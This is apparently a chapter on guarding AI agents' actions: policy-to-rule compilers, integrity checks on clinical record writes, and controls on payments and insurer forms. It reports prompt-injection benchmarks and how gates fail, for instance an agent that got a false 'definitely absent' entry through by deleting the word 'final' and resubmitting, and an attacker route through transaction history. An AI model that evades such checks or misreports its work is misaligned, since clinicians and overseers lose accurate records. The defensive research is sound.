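Prohibitions and preconditions are within a gate's reach, but someone still has to translate them correctly. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured what goes wrong when a language model does the translating. They work at a company called Corners, which is keeping the software proprietary, but they have published the rules it produced and much of their data. NOMOS is a compiler that turns a policy document into fixed rules in four passes:

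1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records where each came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It does this five times because its answers vary.
3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the defective ones. A majority vote across the five attempts removes unstable candidates.
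4. **Materialize.** Ordinary code writes out the surviving rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

Each rule is a tuple, r = (id, type, tools, predicate, clause). The type is either "forbidden" or "precondition". The tools are the operations the rule guards, the predicate is the condition the gate tests, and the clause is the original policy sentence, word for word. A forbidden rule blocks a call while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks the call until its condition is true. If the gate lacks a fact the rule needs, such as a record of an approval, a precondition blocks the call and a forbidden rule lets it pass.

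The model can only choose conditions from a fixed vocabulary. For the three customer-service domains that Yu and colleagues used, the vocabulary has 34 conditions, each with its own code. People write the vocabulary and the tables that list which arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it, so a good deal of the translation is manual. A policy sentence that matches no condition in the vocabulary produces no rule.

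At run time, the gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. It ignores a claim such as "the account holder has approved this transfer" if the claim comes from a document or from the agent itself. Each confirmation also covers only one attempt. In one airline run, a customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a data-format error, and the gate refused the agent's second attempt. The agent then passed the customer to a human. Yu and colleagues defend the refusal because a retry can differ from what the customer approved, though a customer who had already approved that booking might disagree.

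### Two sentences that went wrong

NOMOS's first test material came from τ²-bench, a public test in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by looking up their account. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. Under that rule, the agent could never have authenticated a customer, so every tool would have stayed blocked. The Resolve pass removed the two lookup tools from the rule and kept the rest.

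The airline policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". This sentence became a rule that forbids the operation for updating flights when the booking is in basic economy. The rule passed every check, but it is too broad because the same operation also changes the cabin, and another part of the policy lets basic-economy passengers upgrade while keeping their flights. In a sample of the rule's refusals, Yu and colleagues found four that were unnecessary. Comparing the rule with their hand-written reference rules could not reveal the mistake, because the person who wrote the reference rules had made the same one.

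The Resolve pass can catch only the first sort of error, where a rule can't function. It found many of them:

| Structural defect | Airline candidates | Retail candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for merely reading | 5 | 0 |
| Needs an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
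| Covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

The 79 airline candidates became 10 rules, and the 53 retail candidates became 5. Most of that reduction is harmless, since 42 airline and 45 retail candidates were duplicates from the five attempts. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate experiment, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes, such as proposing an authentication rule for all 14 airline tools, although none of them can authenticate anyone.

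### What the compiled rules changed

Yu and colleagues then ran agents using Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, with and without the gate. They counted violations with the separate hand-written rules because using the compiled rules would have been circular.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
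| Share that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks passed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The airline violation rate needs to be read alongside task success, because a gate that blocked everything would have had no violations. State-changing calls fell by two thirds, from 353 to 116. The agent's task pass rate rose by 8.4 points, which makes the result more credible, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 18.0, so the gain could be noise. The gains in passing the same task two, three or four times were statistically significant.

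The retail results are clearer evidence that the gate reduced violations without reducing activity. With the gate, violations fell from 188 to 40, and the agent still made nearly as many changes. The small drop in tasks passed was not significant.

The measured violation rate depends on how one reads a single sentence about confirmation. If each change needs its own "yes", the airline agent without a gate broke the rules in 66.3% of its changes, and the retail agent in 30.8%. If one "yes" can cover a batch of changes that the agent has announced, the rates are 36.8% and 13.6%. Under this looser reading, the gate still lowers the rates to 2.6% for airline and 5.3% for retail, but it barely increases the number of retail tasks passed without a violation.

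The compiler can also miss rules. It found candidates in only 6 of the 8 airline policy sections and 8 of the 12 retail sections. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses for which it had produced no rule, one of them about where a refund may go. The hand-written rules also missed these violations at first. Yu and colleagues found the gaps only when another language model reviewed a sample of the calls, and they then wrote a rule for each clause by hand.

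### Rules from the policy or from the request

Progent, a system from another research group, can instead use a language model to derive the agent's permissions from each user's request. Yu and colleagues compared it with NOMOS on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public test in which attackers plant instructions in text that the agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policy, so they wrote one, which NOMOS compiled into three rules. The most important rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history.

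| | Attacks that succeeded | User's task done despite attack | User's task done, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic version | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Twelve of the 16 attacks that got past Progent involved two requests, one of which was to pay a bill "like last month". Neither request names the recipient's account, so a policy derived from either one can't restrict where the money goes. The NOMOS rule applies no matter how the user words the request.

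The comparison has weaknesses. Yu and colleagues tested a competitor's system against their own and wrote the policy that theirs used, revising it once after the first version interfered with legitimate tasks. Progent's developers report no successful attacks across AgentDojo with hand-written policies, but those policies weren't available to test. With only 16 user tasks, the difference between the two systems without an attack is not significant.

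The zero also excludes payments to people already in the transaction history, which the rule permits. In 8 of 288 attacked runs with the gate, the attacker's text still prompted the agent to make such a payment. An attacker who could get into the history, for example by sending the victim a small payment, might be able to exploit this, though AgentDojo includes no attack of this kind.

The gate hindered legitimate work much more in some of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks than in others. Without any attack, it reduced the share of tasks completed from 79.2% to 70.8% in banking and from 75.0% to 70.0% in travel, though both differences could be noise. The share fell from 87.5% to 65.0% in office work with emails and files, and from 90.5% to 14.3% on the messaging service Slack.

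Yu and colleagues attribute most of this to whether the target is known before the agent starts. A banking customer usually names the payee or has paid them before. A Slack user may ask the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted, and the agent has to read the messages to find the link. A rule that allows only targets the user has named can't distinguish that link from one an attacker planted. At the clinic, a similar rule would work for "email Dr Shah at this address" but not for "reply to everyone who asked for records this week".

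Compiled rules can also be weaker than the written policy they come from. The travel policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had asked for its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, and one planted event got through.

### Other ways to translate and check

*VeriGuard*, by Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues at Google (2025), takes a more mathematical approach. The system asks the user to clarify ambiguities in a request, then has a language model write a policy function in Python and formal conditions for it. After automatic tests, a program verifier tries to prove the statement {C_pre} p {C_post}, which means that if the conditions C_pre hold before the function p runs, the conditions C_post hold afterwards. If the proof fails, the model receives an error or counterexample and tries again.

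The proof checks the code against the formal conditions, but a language model wrote both, so a misreading of the policy that appears in both can go undetected. If no user is available to answer questions, the system picks the most plausible interpretation itself. A language model also extracts the function's inputs from the agent's data at run time, so although the function is deterministic, the decision as a whole doesn't strictly follow a fixed rule.

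ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues (2025), writes guard code for each tool. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the system regenerates the code until it passes tests based on examples of compliance and violation written by a language model. The tests don't cover situations missing from those examples.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, translate policies into Datalog, a logic language whose rules can also refer to earlier steps. Their system, FORGE, guarantees that the gate enforces the Datalog, provided that every relevant action passes through the gate and its facts are accurate. They state that the translation has no such guarantee, so they check it for coverage (every requirement has a rule) and faithfulness (every rule has support in the text). NOMOS's missing refund rule is a coverage failure, and its basic-economy rule is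 a faithfulness failure.

FORGE was tested on τ²-bench with stronger models than Gemma: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. GPT-5.2 had the largest airline gain, at 14.5 points, while Gemini's score fell by 1.5 points. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues added their rules to a prompt-based defence. The attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%.

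Existing software can check a policy translated into Cedar for contradictions and for rules that can never apply. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, combined those checks with a language model that compares the rules with the original text. All three work at Sondera, which has released an open-source policy harness for agents. They translated an 88-rule policy for medical records and applied the result to recorded runs. Other researchers had already coded 23 of the rules by hand.

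The translated policy would have blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which an agent tried to write to a record, but most of these runs were ordinary tasks with no attacker. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before writing. A live agent might have complied after a refusal and tried again, but in the recorded runs, the rules would have stopped nearly all of the agents' useful writing. Mondl and colleagues say that they measured coverage, not usefulness.

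*AutoCedar* (2026) measures accuracy more directly. Before writing any policy, it uses documents that people have reviewed to define what the policy must do, and it links each part of that definition to its source sentences. In 200 cases with a known correct answer, its policy was equivalent to that answer in 89.0%, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. About one policy in nine was still wrong, which is far too many for a clinic to install them without review.

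### Trial runs

In log-only mode, a gate checks each call and records the decision it would have made, but lets the call through. Staff can then look for unnecessary blocks before any rule holds up real work. NOMOS does this offline by replaying the rules over recorded runs of an ungated agent. It flags each case where a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a particular tool in runs that succeeded.

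The replay caught an error that every structural check had missed. A telecom policy required agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition also applied to the tool for resuming a suspended phone line, but it blocked none of the 44 tool calls there, so the repair only needed to remove the condition from payment requests.

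A 90% refusal threshold flags only gross errors. The basic-economy rule stayed below it, as did a confirmation rule that would have refused 5 of 6 airline bookings. The recorded agent also continues as if the call had not been refused, whereas a live agent could ask for confirmation and try again. The successful runs included no calls to one airline tool, so the replay could not test the rule for that tool.

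The clinic should therefore add invented calls for rare cases, such as an approval that names the wrong insurer or a consent that the patient withdrew an hour ago. A live trial in log-only mode also blocks no calls, so staff would have to approve the agent's forms and emails by hand until the trial ends.

### Versions and signatures

A translated policy goes out of date when either the written policy or the software changes. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending. A new text-message function in the clinic's software would therefore require a new version of the rules and another trial.

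Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that machine-checkable rules for agents usually lack version histories, procedures for changing them and named authorities. They base this on an informal review of existing systems, but the practices they recommend are common in software engineering. AgenticRei implements part of what they recommend by storing a digital fingerprint of the current rules with every entry in the decision log, so an investigator can tell which version produced a decision. The log omits the details of the request, so an investigator could not fully reconstruct the decision from the log alone.

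Version control also guards against what Joshi and colleagues call authority creep, in which staff gradually relax an agent's limits until it has powers that nobody decided to give it. If the payment threshold is part of the versioned rules, raising it leaves a record and needs someone's approval.

None of these studies compares different arrangements for that approval, so who should give it is a matter of judgement. The errors in NOMOS suggest that one signature isn't enough. The person responsible for an airline's policy would know that basic-economy passengers may upgrade, but probably not that the booking software uses one operation for both upgrades and flight changes. An engineer would know about the shared operation, but probably not the upgrade policy. At the clinic, the manager responsible for patient privacy should sign for the meaning of each rule, after reading it beside the original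 sentence and a set of example decisions. An engineer should sign for the list of operations each rule guards. The manager also has to settle questions that the original sentence leaves open, such as whether one approval covers a whole course of treatment. Otherwise the language model or the engineer will settle them without the manager knowing.

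## How can the layer check what an agent writes into a record?

The clinic's rule about outgoing data doesn't cover the knee patient's follow-up status, even though marking it "complete" too early would take her off the nurse's list for follow-up calls. A gate can check who is writing such an entry, which patient it concerns and what evidence the agent cites before the entry reaches the record, but checking whether the entry is true is much harder.

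### The Clark–Wilson model

In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on data integrity. They argued that computer security had concentrated on keeping military secrets and had neglected businesses' need to keep their data correct. That October, 38 specialists met at a workshop to test the paper's model. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the workshop's findings and reprints the paper.

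The model separates trusted data, such as a bank's account balances, from untrusted data, such as a form that has just arrived. Users never change trusted data directly. They run approved procedures, each of which must take the data from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a payment changes two accounts, and the procedure has to complete both changes or neither. The model has nine rules, which the clinic could apply to its agent as follows:

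| Clark–Wilson rule | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| Trusted data changes only through approved procedures | The agent can run "set follow-up status" but can't write to the database |
| Users run only the procedures that someone has authorised for them | The agent can update follow-ups but not diagnoses |
| The system authenticates every user | The platform attaches the agent's identity |
| Only a security officer changes authorisations | Neither the agent nor its builder can extend its powers |
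| Procedures keep the data valid | The status and the nurse's list change together or not at all |
| Procedures validate untrusted input or reject it | A statement in a letter can't become an entry unchecked |
| The system separates duties | The agent proposes closing a follow-up, and the nurse confirms it |
| Every procedure writes to a log | The log shows who changed the status and on what evidence |
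| Someone verifies that the data matches the real world | The nurse phones some of the patients whose follow-ups are "complete" |

The model rests on an argument by induction. Let V be the set of valid states and s₀ the state of the data at the start. If s₀ ∈ V, and every approved procedure p satisfies

s ∈ V ⇒ p(s) ∈ V

then the data remains valid however many procedures run. Some workshop participants doubted that this argument would hold for anything but toy systems. Many thought the hardest step was to show that a group of valid transactions is itself a valid transaction. This is a particular concern with agents, since nobody fixes the order of their steps in advance. The workshop's verdict was that the model was a useful first approximation, but neither complete nor fully consistent.

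Separation of duties makes it harder for anyone to commit fraud or cause an error alone. In a purchasing department, one person requests the goods, another issues the order, a third receives the delivery and a fourth authorises payment. The workshop considered separation weak when two people simply enter the same data. Separation is stronger when the people have different motives and abilities. By that standard, a second copy of the agent's language model would be a weak check on its work.

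### One follow-up update, check by check

For an agent, the approved procedures can be typed commands, which are tool calls with a fixed set of fields that each accept only certain values. For example, the command "set follow-up status" lets the agent choose only a patient, an operation and a status from a short list, and requires it to cite a source. General database access would let the agent change anything its account can reach.

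Suppose the patient tells her family doctor that her follow-up visit went well, and the doctor reports this in a letter to the clinic. The agent proposes the status "complete" and cites the letter. The checks below are adapted from a simulated radiology system that Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues built at the Charité university hospital in Berlin (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, 2026).

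| What the gate checks | A mistake it would catch |
|---|---|
| The patient exists, and the whole command concerns her | The letter is about another patient with the same name |
| The agent's role permits this command | An agent that only books appointments tries to close a follow-up |
| The source exists and concerns this operation | The letter is about an earlier operation on her wrist |
| The agent cites the current version of the source | The doctor has since sent a corrected letter |
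| The record hasn't changed since the agent read it | The nurse reopened the follow-up an hour ago |
| A recorded event supports the status | The clinic booked a visit but has no record that it took place |
| The same command hasn't already run | The agent retries after a delay and creates a second entry |

The proposed update fails the check for a recorded event because the letter only repeats what the patient said, and the clinic has no record of the visit. The gate rejects "complete" and returns the reason, so the agent can leave the follow-up open and ask the nurse to find out what happened.

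Now suppose that a receptionist recorded the visit as attended, but the patient left before anyone examined her. If the agent cites that entry, the command passes every check even though the new status is false. The gate has established that the write is authorised, meaning that a permitted agent is making a permitted change to the right record with the required evidence. It cannot confirm that the follow-up happened, because V in the notation above can contain only conditions that the software can test, and the software has no access to what happened in the examination room.

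The layer should therefore hold some entries as drafts, separate from the committed record, until a person approves them. Committing a draft should take a separate command that the agent can't run. Other software must also distinguish drafts from committed entries. If the program that builds the nurse's list treats a draft "complete" as final, the patient disappears from the list before anyone has approved the change. In the Charité system, each document's metadata includes its status, and one rule stops an agent from describing a report as final while the metadata still marks it as a draft.

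### Hyperscribe: typed commands in a working record system

Typed commands are already in use with real patients. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, an agent that listens to a medical visit and turns the conversation into updates to the patient's chart. Four of the nine authors, including the lead author, work at Canvas Medical, which makes both Hyperscribe and the record system it works in.

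Hyperscribe processes each stretch of audio in four stages:

1. It transcribes the audio and labels the speakers.
2. A language model turns the transcript into instructions, each matched to a type of chart command.
3. The system fills in the fields of each command, using standard codes for diagnoses, medicines and clinical findings.
4. It builds the finished commands with the patient's full chart as context.

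The agent can't invent new kinds of action. It can only use set commands such as "Diagnose", which adds a condition to the patient's problem list, and "Prescribe", which creates a medication order. The designers withhold most of the chart until the last stage, so that the model is less likely to report something from an old entry as if it had come up in the conversation. The system can log every stage, so engineers can trace a wrong entry to the stage where the mistake began.

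This structure makes errors of form easy to detect. In controlled tests of seven versions, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note had at least one error, usually output in an unexpected format or a value of the wrong type. Automatic retries fixed 94.2% of those errors, and 99.6% of all attempts eventually finished.

Errors of meaning are harder to detect. Clinicians who used Hyperscribe with patients submitted 107 comments between September and December 2025, eight of which were about statements attributed to the wrong speaker. In one case, a patient had talked about her father's psychiatric problems, and the agent recorded them as her own. The history was in the right section of the right patient's chart, so a check on format or patient identity would have passed it. After Canvas rewrote the instructions for telling speakers apart and switched to another transcription service, clinicians submitted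 only two more such comments. Shah and colleagues also mention an investigation into one patient's data contaminating another's, the cause of which was still unclear.

The comments came from early adopters who chose to write, so they can't show how often Hyperscribe makes mistakes. For the controlled tests, clinicians wrote scoring criteria for 823 cases, most from real visits. The original version had a median score of 84.0%, and a version with more structured command fields scored 83.6%. When Canvas moved to newer language models, the median rose to 94.7%. Typed commands limit what an agent can do to a chart, but in these tests the quality of the content depended much more on the model than on the command structure.

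### ClinGuard: a decision on each change

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a stricter gate for work such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility after hospital. The agent drafts a structured proposal, and separate software decides whether anything may change. It applies five checks in order:

1. The agent has permission to use this patient's data for this purpose.
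2. Every claim points to a source.
3. The action meets the prerequisites in hospital and insurer policy and breaks no prohibition.
4. The proposal is complete and consistent.
5. A named person is responsible for the action, and signs it if the risk requires that.

The gate can then approve the action, return it for revision, veto it or escalate it to a person. It ties each decision to a digital fingerprint of the data the agent used, so it can detect a proposal based on outdated data. Approved actions run through connectors that have only the permissions each action needs. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

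ClinGuard offers no evidence from live care. Wu and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, do not claim that it improves safety, and plan a trial in Duke University's hospitals. So far they have tested whether the gate catches faults they inserted on purpose. They took 300 proposals and made five faulty copies of each: one lacked a prerequisite, one cited an invented policy number, one skipped a checkpoint, one relied on outdated data, and one reported half-finished work as complete.

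The gate caught 91.1% of the 1,000 faults in records of synthetic patients and 87.4% of the 500 in a research dataset of de-identified hospital records. Most of the faults it missed in the synthetic records were missing prerequisites. Every unaltered proposal in that set already lacked a required document, so the same check often flagged both the altered and unaltered copies, which didn't count as a catch.

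These figures show that the checks mostly work as designed. They are weak evidence about the mistakes agents make on their own, because Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the gate's requirements. No transaction in the test reached approval, partly because the data lacked required forms, so the test can't show whether ClinGuard would let correct work through.

Delay is unlikely to be a problem, as with other gates that use fixed rules. ClinGuard's central check took a median of 13 milliseconds under the heaviest steady load. Write access may be a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues point out that vendors of medical record systems broadly support standard ways of reading data but restrict writing, sometimes to their own platforms. A hospital may have to negotiate with its vendor before an outside agent can write anything.

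### The Charité experiment

Eminovic and colleagues, who reported no funding, measured whether checks at the point of action reduce false entries. Their agents did three kinds of radiology paperwork: summarising a finding and who had been told about it, preparing the radiology section for a tumour board (a meeting of specialists who plan a cancer patient's treatment), and updating the status of a recommended follow-up examination.

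The team created 48 base scenarios with synthetic patients, 16 for each task, and three radiologists agreed on the correct handling of each one. For 43 of them, the team added a second variant in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. These statements contained no instructions to the agent, so the study doesn't cover deliberate attacks that plant such instructions. Six agents attempted all 91 variants in three configurations, for a total of 1,638 episodes. The agents used Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-Sol and four open-weight models: GLM-5.3, MiniMax M3, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B.

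The "permissions only" configuration was already fairly strict. Agents could write only through typed commands, and the system ran eight standard checks, including those for roles, permitted values, mismatched patients, duplicates and conflicting versions. The study therefore measures what further safeguards add to a system that already has much of what Clark and Wilson wanted.

The next configuration added 11 fixed rules. Five check sources, for example whether the cited document exists, is current and belongs to the same patient and examination. Four require the record to support what the agent claims about a report's status, its visibility or an event such as a phone call. One restricts who may receive a document, and the last rejects any claim about status that has no defined check.

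The third configuration added a checker model, a copy of Gemma-4-31B running on the hospital's server. It read each proposed write that had passed the rules, along with every source the agent could open, and checked whether the sources supported the entry.

When the gate blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action twice. Software without a language model then compared every saved statement with the radiologists' reference. The software counted an error as high-severity if the error could have had an immediate consequence for the patient, such as when an agent recorded a finding on the wrong side or wrongly ruled one out.

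| Averages across the six agents | Permissions only | With 11 fixed rules | With rules and checker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 12.7 to 26.2% | 11.0 to 22.3% | 8.0 to 18.4% |
| Errors without a misleading document | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| Errors with a misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Task success | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

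High-severity errors were 2.8 percentage points lower with the rules alone, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5, so the rules may have had no effect. A second analysis of the same data, which compared odds instead of percentages, did find a reduction (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.65 to 0.96), so the rules probably help a little.

The evidence for both safeguards together is better. They reduced errors by 6.2 points (interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. The checker model accounted for 3.5 points of this (0.7 to 6.3). But these pooled comparisons were exploratory. The team had planned to analyze each agent separately, and in that analysis the effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

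The choice of agent mattered more than the safeguards. With permissions only, high-severity errors ranged from 7.3% of episodes for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. Sonnet may have had some advantage because another Claude model helped draft the scenarios, although the radiologists revised them all.

These percentages don't estimate how often agents make mistakes in a real hospital, because the patients were invented, the documents were in German and contained only text, and the team planted misleading information in almost half the variants.

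### Why most of the errors survived

Agents that made serious errors had usually found the misleading document and misjudged it, rather than read too little. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that contained one, and the share was the same whether or not a high-severity error followed. Of the 268 seriously wrong statements they wrote in these episodes, 156 (58%) cited the misleading document as a source. MiniMax M3 was an exception, since it made most of its serious errors in these episodes without opening the document.

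A fixed rule can confirm that a letter exists, is current and concerns the right patient. The Charité rules don't evaluate the letter's meaning, so an agent that relies on a misleading letter and cites it correctly can satisfy every rule.

One scenario closely resembles the clinic's. A scan shows a mass on a patient's adrenal gland, and the radiologist recommends an MRI within six months. Her family doctor then writes that, according to the patient, another practice has done the MRI and found nothing unusual, but no report is available. The agent should leave the follow-up unresolved and ask for clarification. With permissions only, four of the six agents made a high-severity error. With the rules and the checker model, one of those four, GLM-5.3, corrected itself after the gate blocked its attempts. The other three revised their blocked actions but still ended with a high-severity error.

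An agent may still make a serious error after the gate blocks a wrong action. In another case, an agent recorded a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) as "definitely absent" and presented this as the result of a final report. It had relied on an outside scan from two days earlier. The hospital's own report was still a draft, and an automated alert had flagged a possible clot. The gate blocked the entry because there was no final report, but accepted it after the agent removed the word "final" and resubmitted the rest. Across the study, a high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes in which the gate had correctly blocked something.

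The safeguards worked better when the sources directly contradicted the entry. In one case, a lung nodule had grown from 12 to 17 millimetres and the latest report recommended a biopsy, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to record the investigation as complete. A fixed rule flagged a source from a different examination, and the checker model flagged an invented quotation. The agent corrected the citation but kept the "complete" status, so the checker blocked the entry again because the report called for a biopsy. On its third attempt, the agent correctly recorded that the recommendation had changed.

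Of the high-severity errors, 55% arose when the agent reported its task as complete, and the rest arose when it wrote the entry. A gate that checks entries but not the agent's final report would therefore miss a large share of these errors. For example, an agent might save an accurate description of a dangerous finding, then report the task as complete without having asked anyone to tell the patient's doctor.

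### The price in unnecessary blocks

Most of the actions the gate blocked would have caused no violation. The share was 64% (125 of 196) with fixed rules alone and 68% (404 of 595) with the checker model added. With fixed rules alone, about half of the unnecessary blocks came from the rule that refuses any status claim without a defined check. The clinic could reduce these blocks by defining checks for the claims its agent makes most often.

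These blocks didn't measurably reduce task success, because the agents could revise their work and try again. In a hospital, each block would require another attempt or take up a person's time. Some blocks also left work undone. In the scenario with the collapsed lung, the gate unnecessarily blocked MiniMax M3's summary four times. The agent then asked for clarification and finished without making a high-severity error, but it saved no summary for the doctors to read.

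There was no sign that a stronger checker reduced high-severity errors. Eminovic and colleagues repeated the test for two agents with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the checker, and high-severity errors were 2.1 points higher than with the smaller model, with an interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher. The stronger checker blocked 135 actions, compared with 240 for the smaller model, but a similar proportion of its blocks were justified (28% and 32%). Eminovic and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come from misleading content that appears well supported. This was a single run with two agents, and it doesn't settle how useful checker models are for other decisions.

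### From authorised entries to true ones

The one Clark and Wilson requirement that a gate can't meet by itself is to verify data against the real world. The 1987 workshop compared this to auditors writing to a company's customers to confirm that a transaction happened as recorded. Similarly, the clinic's nurse could phone some of the patients whose follow-ups the agent has marked as complete. The calls would also let the clinic estimate how many of its entries are false, which it can't do from a log of authorised writes.

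Checking a sample isn't enough for entries that remove a patient from someone's attention. The clinic could let the agent record evidence about a follow-up but leave the final change to the nurse. Eminovic and colleagues recommend that a person confirm a task before it is closed. They also recommend warnings and a required statement of uncertainty when sources conflict, and caution that incorrect AI output can mislead the people who review it. It would therefore be sensible for the nurse to read the family doctor's letter before the agent's summary.

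A true entry can go out of date. For example, a follow-up marked "no problems" in March shouldn't count as current evidence in November. Participants at the workshop proposed recording when someone last verified each piece of data and reporting overdue checks. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar but still untested design for medical AI, in which each result would have a set period of validity.

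The workshop also concluded that a system may need special procedures for corrections, because books can balance and still contain an error. At the clinic, a correction should be a typed command too. It should keep the old entry visible, record who changed it and why, and put the patient back on the nurse's list.

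## How can it control forms, filings and payments that are hard to undo?

Once the agent submits the knee patient's authorisation form, people at the insurer act on it, and the clinic can't correct the insurer's records as it can its own. A submission can also have legal effect, as when a tax return changes what someone owes. Submissions often include a named person's statement that the contents are true, so if the agent enters the wrong diagnosis, the doctor has vouched for it. If there is a deadline, waiting can do as much harm as a mistake. A submission often can't be undone, because a correction may not reverse a decision the insurer has already made.

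OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, which covers an early browser agent, describes a policy that sorts actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Its example is an agent that buys the wrong pair of shoes. A customer can usually return the shoes, but a false statement to an insurer is harder to undo, so it needs stricter controls.

### The insurer's form, control by control

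The layer first compares each field with its source. The insurance number must match the patient's record, the diagnosis must match the doctor's latest signed entry, and the number of physiotherapy sessions must match the referral. It is safer for the layer to copy these values itself, so that the agent chooses only the patient and the referral. Someone still has to read free text, such as the reason for treatment.

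*Agenra*, the gate with a core written in Lean, can also check where a value came from. In its main example, an agent has to send Alice a public version of a confidential report. The text must come from the filter that removes the private fields, and identical text from anywhere else doesn't qualify. The address must match the result of one designated directory lookup. If a later lookup returns a different address, the gate accepts neither for the rest of the task. A clinic could protect suppliers' bank account numbers in the same way. These rules can have gaps. The example's original rule checked only that the text came from the filter, so an attacker's text would have qualified after passing through it. A second rule about the filter's input closed that gap.

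Once the fields match, the layer freezes the form by storing its exact content and attachments. Any later change creates a new form, which has to go through the checks again. *Agenra* requires a new approval even if the agent regenerates an approved text word for word.

The gate then checks that the person approving the action is allowed to sign. A receptionist might be allowed to approve an appointment email, but the treating doctor must approve the insurer's form through her own login. The hold also has to end before the deadline. If the form is due on Friday and an unanswered hold lasts until Monday, the hold is effectively a refusal, so the layer should alert a deputy well before Friday.

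Next, the gate searches for any pending or accepted request for the same patient, treatment and dates, because two staff members may each have asked the agent to file the form.

The clinic also needs limits on single actions and on their total. Suppose the agent can pay suppliers. A payment of x passes only if

x ≤ L and S + x ≤ T

where L is the limit for one payment, T is the limit for the period, and S is the total of all payments in that period that have gone out or might still do so. Without T, an agent with a $1,000 limit could pay a $5,000 bill in five parts. A restriction on recipients, like the main rule in Yu and colleagues' banking tests, wouldn't by itself prevent this. For the insurer's form, the limits could be 12 sessions per request, 30 sessions per patient per year and 20 forms an hour.

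The layer then submits the form and waits for a receipt. It should compare the patient, treatment and reference number on the receipt with the frozen form, and mark the form "submitted" only if they match. A staff member should get a daily list of forms without receipts and receipts without forms. A receipt without a form is more alarming, because it suggests something reached the insurer without passing the gate.

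### When no reply comes

Suppose the layer sends the form ten minutes before the deadline and the connection times out. The insurer may never have received the form, or it may have registered it and only the receipt got lost. The clinic gets the same error message in both cases. If the agent tries again, the insurer may end up with two requests for the same treatment, but without a retry the patient may miss the deadline.

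Programmers usually solve this problem with a unique request number, often called an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If s is the state of the insurer's files and f is the effect of the submission, this means that f(f(s)) = f(s). At the clinic, it would work like this:

1. Before the first attempt, the layer creates a request number and stores it with the frozen form.
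2. It sends the form and the number. The insurer's system registers the form and stores the number with the receipt, but the reply gets lost.
3. After the timeout, the layer sends the same form with the same number.
4. The insurer's system finds the number in its files, so it registers nothing new and returns the original receipt.

If the first attempt never arrived, the insurer's system has no record of the number and registers the form as new. Either way, the insurer ends up with one form.

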